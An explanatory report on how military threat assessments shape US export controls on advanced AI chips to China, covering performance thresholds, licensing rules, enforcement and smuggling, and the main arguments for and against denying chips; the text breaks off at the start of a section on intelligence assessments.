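# How military threat assessments shape export controls on advanced chips

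## Advanced chips, armed forces and export controls

Export controls on advanced chips are government rules that restrict the sale of the most powerful computer processors to foreign buyers. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. They mainly cover the data-centre processors that companies use to build large artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the H100 and H200 from the American firm Nvidia.

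The US government defends its export controls on advanced chips mostly on military grounds. The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that issues export rules and licences for goods with civilian and military uses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) links advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance, and states that China wants to use AI models trained on such chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

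The military case for export controls on advanced chips rests on a threat assessment, which is a judgement of what a foreign military intends, what technology it can obtain, what it could do with that technology, and how much that would matter. Almost none of these chips will ever be used inside a weapon, so the judgement is harder than it would be for a missile engine.

### The chip in the data centre and the chip in the weapon

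The processors inside missiles and drones have to be small, run on little power, survive heat and vibration, and do a narrow job such as reading a sensor or steering. Nvidia's H100 chip, by contrast, draws up to 700 watts, holds 80 gigabytes of memory, and goes into servers with four or eight of the chips, according to the company. Operators connect these servers, sometimes by the thousand.

Texas Instruments (2023) lists a peak speed of 2 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers for its AM62A, a commercial processor for machine vision. An H100 reaches nearly 2,000 trillion at the same precision. The AM62A is not a weapons component, and the comparison is only one of scale, but a processor of roughly that speed can already recognise objects in a camera image.

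The difference between training a model and running it connects the two kinds of chip. Engineers train a model by giving it enormous numbers of examples. After each batch, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results, and can last for months. Running a model, which engineers call inference, produces an answer from an input without changing the weights. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but millions of answers together take a lot.

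A military developer could train a target-recognition model in a data centre, shrink it, and load it onto a small processor aboard a drone. Someone who takes apart the wreck of that drone will find the small processor but learn nothing about the chips used to train the model. A large language model that sorts intelligence reports for a headquarters, by contrast, needs data-centre chips for both training and daily use.

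Compute is the processing power available to a user, from chips owned or rented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why governments try to control compute rather than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need facilities that use a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips. Regulators can also write rules in terms of operations per second, which is a measurable quantity.

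### Total processing performance

The quantity that US rules use is total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but multiplying the operation rate by the bit length cancels that gain, so a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting a different bit length. If the scores do differ, the highest one counts. BIS adopted this score in October 2023, after companies complained that there was more than one way to calculate the previous one.

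The data sheet contains a trap. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk beside the figure. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which describes the chips in the university's own cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the value halves without it. Sparsity is a shortcut: if enough of the numbers in a calculation are zero, the chip skips them and finishes sooner. TPP ignores the shortcut. For the H100 the sum is therefore

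1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The 8-bit figures give the same TPP (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832). Anyone who forgets to halve gets nearly 32,000. This mistake matters because, since January 2026, the rules have treated chips for China more leniently if their TPP is below 21,000. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, would wrongly appear to exceed that threshold.

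Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the rules of October 2023. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, a trade-press account of Nvidia's specifications, gives it 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

One of the thresholds of October 2023 is 2,400, so the H20 slips under it by little more than one per cent. The thresholds also involve performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added density because a buyer could otherwise get round a limit on single chips by purchasing a larger number of smaller ones. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits:

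| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | exporter may notify BIS instead, which has 25 days to respond |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | exporter may notify BIS instead, which has 25 days to respond |

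The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100 design, which measures about 814 square millimetres. That puts its density near 2.9, and it falls outside all four rows. An engineer's reference page, arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, pointed out that the limits left room for a chip with modest arithmetic and fast data transfer, and named the then-rumoured H20 as an example. (Falling outside the table does not guarantee a sale. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China anyway.)

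TPP measures only arithmetic, so it misses how fast a chip can move data. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, yet its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. A language model that writes an answer has to fetch its weights from memory again for each word or piece of a word, and the arithmetic units are often idle while they wait. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimated that one of the new China chips would run language models over 20 per cent faster than an H100, and its headline names the H20. The estimate was based on specifications, before the chip went on sale, but the memory figures are consistent with it. TPP is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, but it can be badly misleading about how well the chip runs a trained model.

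### Licences, and what triggers them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Most goods do not need one. When a rule requires a licence, the exporter applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule usually states whether officials will presume approval, presume denial (which is close to a ban), or review applications case by case, with no presumption either way. The licence requirement covers shipments from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and, often, transfers between parties within the same foreign country.

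A country-wide control requires a licence for every buyer in a country, whether a hospital or an air force. The October 2023 limits work this way for China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and a further group of countries through which BIS feared chips would be diverted to China. They also apply to firms elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in China. The broadest such control was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which imposed licence requirements for the most advanced chips worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

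End-user controls restrict exports to specific organisations or to categories of buyer. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The restricted categories include "military end users", which covers armed services and organisations whose work supports military uses. Other rules also use such categories. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an authorisation that allows trusted data centres abroad to receive controlled chips. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires that these centres have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users.

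The Pentagon compiles the 1260H list, named after a section of a US defence act, to identify companies it considers Chinese military companies. People often confuse it with the Entity List, but a company on the 1260H list can still buy chips if no other rule prevents the sale.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. The newest example, from November 2026, concerns rented compute. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not regard renting as exporting, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could still rent time on one in a third country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS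 describes the new rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the restrictions on physical shipment.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the limit is about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites. Renting below that limit remains outside this particular control. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the old position may not protect everyone who relied on it.

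A rule like this depends heavily on the word "knows". Ansari observes that chip controls rely on a government being able to check who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale, but provide no means of doing so.

### How a US rule applies to a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, so a shipment could travel from Taiwan to Shenzhen without entering the United States. The United States claims authority over such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. The rule subjects a foreign-made item to US export rules if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Since nearly every factory that can make advanced chips uses American tools, the rule can apply even to chips that non-American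 companies design and make.

BIS has extended the rule to more countries over time. The 2023 version covered chips bound for China and the other listed countries, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps a worldwide scope. A separate test applies to foreign products that merely contain American parts. It normally exempts products with a small American share, but the control on data centres allows no such exemption.

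### Military-civil fusion and intelligentization

American arguments about chips repeatedly refer to military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian technology and the defence sector. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015. It covers shared laboratories, defence contracts for private firms, and the movement of people and inventions in both directions.

China's policy of lowering barriers between its civilian and military sectors affects which export control will work. If the army buys chips under its own name, an end-user control is enough. If a university or cloud company buys them and then works for the army, the exporter sees only a civilian customer, and a country-wide control begins to look like the only dependable option. The policy is evidence of what the state wants, but it does not establish that any given company has provided compute to the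 army, so it does not by itself justify treating every Chinese buyer as a military buyer.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the term "intelligentization" for the stage of modernisation in which AI is present throughout warfare. In PLA writing, this stage follows mechanisation (engines and armour) and informatisation (sensors and networks). The term covers both a drone that picks out a vehicle by itself and a model that helps a general compare plans. The drone may need only a small onboard processor, while the planning model may need a data centre, so analysts cannot infer from the term alone how many advanced chips the PLA requires.

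### Intent, access, capability, consequence

A threat assessment has to answer four questions, and it takes different evidence to answer each.

Intent is what the foreign military wants. BIS made a claim about intent in 2023 when it wrote that China seeks advanced chips to build AI models for military advantage. If a PLA unit asked for H100s in a request for proposal (RFP), a published notice inviting suppliers to bid, that would be narrower evidence of intent. It would show that the unit wanted the chips, but not that anyone delivered them.

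Access means what the military can get by purchase, smuggling, rental or domestic production. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited press and other open reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and used them to run data centres outside China. These reports are fairly good evidence of a route to the chips, but they describe companies as the users and do not show whether the PLA got any time on those machines.

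Capability is what the military could do with the chips once it had them. It depends on the type of chip, so an analyst can't judge it just by knowing that the PLA has AI chips. For example, a headquarters with 1,000 H20s would have the combined TPP of about 150 H100s, which is very little for training a leading model, but it could run an existing language model over intercepted messages at a respectable speed.

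Consequence is how much difference the chips would make to a military, compared with what it would have had anyway and with what its rivals have. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026 includes a judgement of this kind. Exporters of H200-class chips to China must certify that total shipments of the product there will not exceed half of what they ship to customers in the United States. BIS explains that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The comparison is between the two countries as a whole, and the cap does not depend on how many of the chips the PLA receives.

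Evidence that an army wants advanced chips does not show that it can get them, or that it would use them to fight better. It may fail to get H100s, or get them and use them for administrative work such as payroll.

### The main US chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first country-wide controls on advanced AI chips for China, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
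- 25 October 2023: BIS publishes the TPP and performance density limits and extends the controls to more countries, with effect from 17 November.
- October 2024: BIS creates the authorisation for trusted data centres abroad.
- December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on.
- 13 January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with general compliance due on 15 May.
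- January 2025: The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes chip factories presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves exports of H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS adds the control on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, requires licences for five more countries, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

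## The reasoning for denying advanced chips, and the reasoning against

The chip rules cost American companies sales and have strained relations with China, so the military case for them has to outweigh a real loss. The case rests on six premises:

1. Advanced AI will matter in war.
2. Advanced AI needs large amounts of compute.
3. China cannot make enough good chips itself.
4. Chips sold to Chinese civilians help the PLA, which gets hold of either the chips or the models that civilians train on them.
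5. The United States and its allies can enforce a denial.
6. The gain in security exceeds the economic and diplomatic cost.

Most of the questions in this debate are factual. Researchers can measure how much compute a leading model takes, estimate what Chinese factories make, trace chips from resellers to army units, and look for smuggled servers. But the evidence is often poor, and the answers change from year to year. The claim that advanced AI will matter in war is a forecast. Whether the benefits of denying chips outweigh the harms is a judgement about risk, and two officials who agree on every number can still disagree because one would accept more harm to avoid a small chance of disaster.

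The premises also hold to different degrees, and a control's effect on the PLA depends on the product of those degrees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that free trade would bring China a million chips, a control stops 60 per cent of them, and 5 per cent of the stopped chips would have been used for PLA work. The control then keeps 30,000 chips from the PLA (1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.05). An official who believes that the PLA benefits from every model a Chinese company trains would count all 600,000. The two estimates differ twentyfold because they rest on different beliefs about how civilian technology reaches the military.

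### Three ideas of what AI would do in a war

*What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology* (Kannan and Rizvi, 2022) lists the military uses that BIS named when it issued the first chip controls. Some use AI to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. Others are calculations for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The case for controls based on these calculations does not depend on a forecast about AI, because weapons laboratories have used supercomputers for decades.

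The usual argument about the AI uses is an analogy. *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (Allen, 2023) compares AI with electricity and computers, which now play some part in nearly everything the US military does, although some uses arrived decades before others. Gregory Allen, who had earlier directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also warned that a country can have a technology and fail to use it. A Soviet physicist, Petr Ufimtsev, worked out key theory for stealth aircraft in 1962, but the United States fielded such aircraft in 1981 and the Soviet Union never did. Allen feared that America might repeat the Soviet mistake with AI, but China could also make it, by getting all the chips it wants and using them badly.

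A third idea, held by some advocates of controls, is that the first country to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive advantage over every other. *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, by Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, describes this advantage as theoretical and five to ten years away. Triolo also wrote in early 2026 that no military had gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model. "Decisive" is a demanding standard, and a model that helps a headquarters read intelligence reports twice as fast would be worth having without meeting it. Someone whose real worry is superintelligence would see every large Chinese data centre as a threat, whoever owns it, and wouldn't be moved by evidence about what the PLA does with its computers now.

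### Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, set out the official aim in a speech three weeks before the first chip controls. For years the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, an approach Sullivan called a "sliding scale". Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, rejected that approach for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, where he said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

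A fixed limit on the speed of chips sold to China soon leaves a wider gap than a limit that stays two generations behind the best American chip. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. If China may always buy chips two generations old, America's best chip stays four times as fast as the best one on sale to China. If the limit stays fixed at the speed of today's best chip, the ratio reaches 8 after three generations and 32 after five. The gap widens only while China makes no chips faster than the limit, which is why the October 2022 rules also covered chipmaking equipment.

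Sullivan said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, and that this showed export controls could not only be preventive but also, over time, degrade an enemy's capabilities on the battlefield. The comparison with China is loose, because Russia needed ordinary chips for weapons it was already firing, whereas the controls on China concern data-centre chips, and many of the capabilities these might support do not exist yet.

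The larger difficulty is that "as large as possible" sets no limit. Officials cannot use it to decide how much lost trade another month of lead is worth, and withholding nearly any useful technology would extend the lead a little. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technological rivalry with China, but the 2022 formula does not provide one.

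### Allen's case for controlling the whole country

The fullest argument for applying the October 2022 rules to every Chinese buyer is Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published days after the rules. It starts from an earlier restriction that failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Intel's direct sales ended, but shell companies then bought the processors, and the university went on to build world-leading supercomputers with the banned chips.

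The end-user control failed even though Intel had obeyed it. Kannan and Rizvi note that BIS also blamed military-civil fusion for weakening such controls. Allen read the new rules as an admission that the United States could keep these chips from China's military only by ending their sale to the whole country. Allen's shorter CSIS piece, *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, adds that American firms had consistently complied with the earlier rules, but resellers inside China still reliably supplied the military.

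The Xeon episode is good evidence that end-user controls fail for a product that civilians can buy freely, but much weaker evidence that country-wide controls succeed, since a shell company can also operate in Malaysia. A country-wide control adds a border crossing, which raises the smuggler's price and risk.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* goes further than Allen. It calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China and describes civilian and military distinctions there as "effectively meaningless". That overstates the point, since nearly all the buyers may still be civilian. Triolo objects that every military draws on civilian technology and that American AI companies work openly with the Pentagon. This is true, but it hardly helps the case for selling, since it suggests that civilian AI is useful to armed forces generally.

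Models are easier to transfer than chips. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a PLA laboratory can download them without using a reseller and without the developer even knowing. No end-user rule can prevent this, which is probably the best reason for a country-wide control. But American developers publish some of their models too, so denying compute to a Chinese company weakens the PLA by this route only if the company would have trained a better model than any other the PLA could get.

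The Xeon case doesn't show what share of civilian-bought chips ended up in military hands when sales were still legal, or how often PLA units rely on models that Chinese companies trained. Knowing both would do much to settle the matter.

### Feith's case that compute will decide the competition

In June 2026 David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued before the Senate Banking Committee for denying China advanced chips. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, named talent, capital, energy, data and compute as what would decide the AI competition between the United States and China, and said that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute". China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government that can mobilise money, but it is short of chips. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as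 the United States in 2026. Developers need chips to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so the shortage holds back everything else.

Feith gave two examples from warfare. Israel struck dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the June 2025 war, and Ukraine launched drones deep inside Russia against strategic aircraft on the ground. Both operations show what precise targeting can do, but Feith gave no figure for the compute either one used. They are therefore much better evidence that AI matters in war than that data-centre chips decide the outcome.

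Data can be scarcer than compute in military work, and Allen, an advocate of the controls, gives the clearest account of this. Satellites constantly photograph foreign forces, and analysts can label the pictures and train a model on them, but those pictures are no use for training a missile's guidance computer. A country at peace has few chances to collect the data that a robotic tank would need for aiming at an enemy. In 2023 Allen called data, money and personnel the principal limits on China's AI. By December 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025) described the disparity in computing resources as the largest single American advantage. The two statements are consistent if compute mainly limits large general models and data mainly limits the narrow software inside weapons.

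Much of Feith's testimony lists ways around the controls. By one estimate, the chips smuggled to China through 2025 were equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with a median of about 660,000, roughly a third of the country's compute. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia. Reuters reported that the company's servers had reached two universities with close ties to the PLA that were already on the Entity List. Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad had apparently also been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, because the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without replacing it. Feith also complained about rented compute, which BIS restricted five months later.

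Enforcement was weak long before that. In 2023 Allen reported that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and recommended another $44.6 million a year for the bureau. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's best chips from China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). Three weeks later, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott said at a hearing on smuggling that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

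Feith reads the smuggling as a sign that the policy is working. It does show that Chinese buyers badly want these chips. But light smuggling would surely count as success too, so no amount of smuggling could count against the policy. A fairer test is to compare how much compute China has with how much it would have had under free sales. If it would have had much more, the policy can be useful even when many chips get through.

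### Kumar's objection: better chips mainly save money

Rakesh Kumar, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, denies that China needs advanced chips. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argues that they "simply reduce the cost of AI". A developer with faster chips needs fewer of them, and less electricity, to do the same work. A developer with slower chips can compensate by buying more of them, writing more efficient software or connecting the chips better. Chips are also only one of the costs of AI, along with engineers, data, energy and buildings, and China has cost advantages in several of these.

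A small formula makes the argument easier to test. Let s be the share of chips in the total cost of an AI system, and k the factor by which the cost of chips for the same work goes up under a ban. The total cost is then multiplied by

1 + s × (k − 1).

If a ban triples the cost of chips, the system becomes twice as expensive when chips are half its original cost, and one and a half times as expensive when they are a quarter. An ordinary company might give up at that price, but a government that considers the system vital to its defence probably would not. Kumar expects China to absorb the extra cost of military AI.

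Kumar adds that many applications do not need the best models. Facial recognition, logistics, network security and much of robotics can run on simpler models, which developers can build with chips that China makes itself. For weapons, this is the article's strongest argument. Its suggestion that the benefits of the most advanced models were levelling off is weaker. Within months Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, and Feith cited its abilities in cyber operations as a warning to senators.

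Defenders of the controls answer that the formula assumes a buyer can always get more chips by paying more. If Chinese factories can't make enough and smugglers can't bring in enough, more money does not help. Allen quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. In 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing resources its most severe problem. Chinese executives have a reason to complain because they would like the bans lifted, but admitting to a shortage does not reassure their investors and customers.

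Both sides cite China's engineers and electricity. Kumar thinks these can take the place of better chips, while Rush Doshi, a former China official at the National Security Council, thinks better chips are the one input China still lacks. After President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, Doshi warned that China's strengths in both areas made the decision "possibly decisive in the AI race" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

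The executives quoted by Allen run commercial businesses, however, and an army may need far fewer chips. Project Maven, the Pentagon's early programme for using AI, had to build its computing infrastructure from scratch, and its budget eventually passed $250 million a year, according to CSIS. Allen gives a price of $25,000 to $60,000 for a leading AI chip in 2025, so $250 million would buy some 4,000 to 10,000 chips if the programme spent all of it on them. The largest civilian cluster at the time had more than 200,000. A PLA programme of Maven's size would need only a small share of Huawei's output, even by low estimates, and Beijing can give the army priority.

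Kumar is therefore probably right about much direct military use. The case for denial is stronger for large general models, which take hundreds of thousands of chips and which the PLA would get from civilian developers. To settle the rest, analysts would need to know how much compute the PLA's most valuable uses require and whether Chinese models fall further behind American ones as the gap in chips grows.

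Allen wants policy to make China's goals "as expensive and complicated as possible". Kumar allows that raising China's costs might make sense if it cost the United States nothing. Both agree that the controls raise costs for China, but they disagree about how much that achieves and what it costs the United States.

### Triolo's objection: a small yard that kept growing

The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning it would closely guard a few critical technologies and leave other trade alone. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the administration wanted to restrict only the most advanced chips and let American firms keep selling the rest. The first rule was meant to be narrow. It covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with very fast connections to other chips, which left out game console processors.

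Triolo argues that the controls now cover whole supply chains. The 2022 rules counted factories as advanced if they could make logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation, although industry leaders had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer technology). The rules also covered memory chips. The Commerce Department put the Chinese memory maker YMTC on the Entity List partly because it might supply Huawei, and Triolo points out that the products included memory for smartphones. By his count, the department has added more than a thousand Chinese firms to the list since 2022. Triolo writes that controls this broad look like a way to slow China's economy. Chinese commentators say the same. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who accuse American officials of stretching the definition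 of national security.

Triolo is a little unfair to Sullivan's speech. Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy national security imperatives, but he applied the phrase about the largest possible lead to chips. Other officials were less careful. According to Kannan and Rizvi, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said in 2022 that he would put money on similar controls in areas like biotechnology.

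The main complaint, made by Triolo, is that no official carried out a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, so their supporters cannot state what gain offsets the losses. Economists at the New York Federal Reserve found in 2024 that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms that make the protected technologies. The controls may also hurt the American military. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made with them, and American missile guidance systems contain such magnets. Triolo treats this as retaliation for the chip controls, but China announced the licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls are at best part of the explanation.

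Allen's CSIS account of the 2022 rules contains a reply to the charge that they grew for economic reasons, which is that each restriction protects the one before it. If the United States had banned only chip sales, Chinese customers would have turned to Chinese chip designers, giving them the revenue and scale they lacked. So Washington also restricted chip design software. Designers could then have used pirated software and Chinese factories, so it restricted the machines that factories need, and then the components for making those machines. This is a fair defence of the controls on equipment for advanced chips. But it also suggests that controls on chips were never going to stay narrow, and it does not obviously justify restrictions on a supplier of phone memory.

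On cost, Allen argues that the controls moved demand for advanced tools without destroying it. The finance chief of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told investors in 2024 that it bases its forecasts on global demand for chips, with no separate element for China. If a factory isn't built in Shanghai, another is built in Taiwan or Arizona with the same machines. This is more reassuring for ASML, which has little competition for its most advanced machines, than for firms whose tools Chinese rivals are learning to copy.

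BIS could answer much of Triolo's criticism by stating which military capability each control delays, and by how long. If officials can do this for AI chips but not for memory, the controls should no longer cover memory. Triolo proposes returning to a sliding scale, with "advanced" redefined to mean Nvidia's Rubin chips of 2026 or the Feynman chips due in 2028. China could then buy Blackwells, and the US lead would stay roughly constant instead of widening.

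### The dependence argument: sell, and keep the customer

Another objection is that America should sell China some chips, even though China is a rival and chips matter. In July 2025, when the administration decided to allow sales of the H20 again, Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", The Hill reports. The stack is the chips plus the software and tools that developers use on them.

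Software is mostly what keeps Chinese customers with Nvidia. Its CUDA platform makes it much easier to write programs for its chips, and a customer who switches to Huawei has to redo much of the hard work that CUDA has already done. Before the controls, Nvidia made about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Continued sales would deprive Huawei of customers and bring in money for American research. They would also preserve American leverage, because the United States could threaten to stop them. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, argues that restrictions have hastened China's rise by giving Chinese suppliers a protected market.

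Nvidia's chief executive makes the same argument. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", provided that America gets the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. As ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes, Nvidia has a financial interest in the answer: Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion. (Huang has also said repeatedly that the Chinese military is not interested in Nvidia's products, a claim that Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes.)

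The dependence argument holds even if the PLA uses American chips, because America can cut off the PLA's supply of those chips but not of Huawei's.

Critics doubt that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. In September 2025, weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales, the Chinese government banned its firms from buying Nvidia products. ITIF takes this as proof that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted. The Chinese ban is at least as strong as evidence that Beijing will not let its companies stay dependent on American chips even when they can buy them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the sales strategy conflicts with China's drive for self-reliance, and Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* also considers lasting dependence unlikely.

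China's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip controls. Its plan to replace imported chips in key industries dates from 2015. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 people, some of them at its suppliers, to remove American technology from its factories. Allen argues that if America offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep paying its own shipyards. Chips, unlike submarines, have buyers outside the military and developers who may have spent ten years learning to program them, so the comparison understates how strongly software can tie users to a supplier. It is more convincing about how the Chinese state would behave. Allen concedes that American controls, starting with those on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, strengthened China's desire to make its own chips, but argues that desire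 alone isn't enough to build a factory.

The US must separately decide how advanced a chip to sell. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build". Feith describes the H200 as far beyond anything China can produce at scale, so selling it would give China more capability than is needed to keep it dependent on American chips. The H20 was closer to what Lutnick described.

The dependence argument would be much stronger if Chinese companies bought many American chips and ordered fewer from Huawei as a result. So far nobody has been able to observe this. According to Feith, China had received no H200s by April 2026, and in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them there despite having government approval.

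Leverage also weakens over time. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, raised the question of whether the United States had squandered future leverage over Chinese AI and weapons by acting when it did. But a threat to stop sales loses force as the customer's alternatives improve, so a government that keeps waiting may have no leverage left. Chips already sold keep working for years, and a cut-off during a crisis would do little to a PLA that had stockpiled them.

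## Assessments by intelligence agencies, defence departments and commissions

Three annual American reports assess China's armed forces and their use of AI: the Pentagon's report on Chinese military power, the intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment, and the report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it. The commission makes the boldest claims about chips. In November 2026 it told Congress that China was trying to evade export controls to get chips for its military AI, and that the controls were the main reason China had much less compute than the United States.

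### The Pentagon on Chinese military power

The latest edition is the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). Congress has required such a report for 25 years, according to the preface reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025). The report can draw on secret intelligence, but the public version contains only what can be safely released. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) notes that this edition concentrates on new developments and does not repeat earlier analysis. The Pentagon may therefore still be worried about a subject that this edition omits.

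According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon told Congress that China had been catching up with the United States in generative AI. Outsiders can check much of this by testing the models that Chinese developers publish. But the claim is about China's AI developers in general, not about anything the PLA itself has built. It also doesn't settle the argument over export controls, since opponents can argue that China caught up despite the controls, and supporters that it would have caught up sooner without them.

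The Pentagon can observe far more of China's preparations over Taiwan than of its military computing. In 2024, according to the passage quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), China "tested essential components" of its options for an invasion, with exercises to strike targets at sea and on land, hit US forces in the Pacific and block access to key ports. Analysts can observe such exercises by satellite and from ships, but they have to infer the purpose. Preparation for an invasion is a reasonable inference here, although a navy might also practise blocking ports for a blockade alone. For military computing, satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines, but not what the chips inside are doing.

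### The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment

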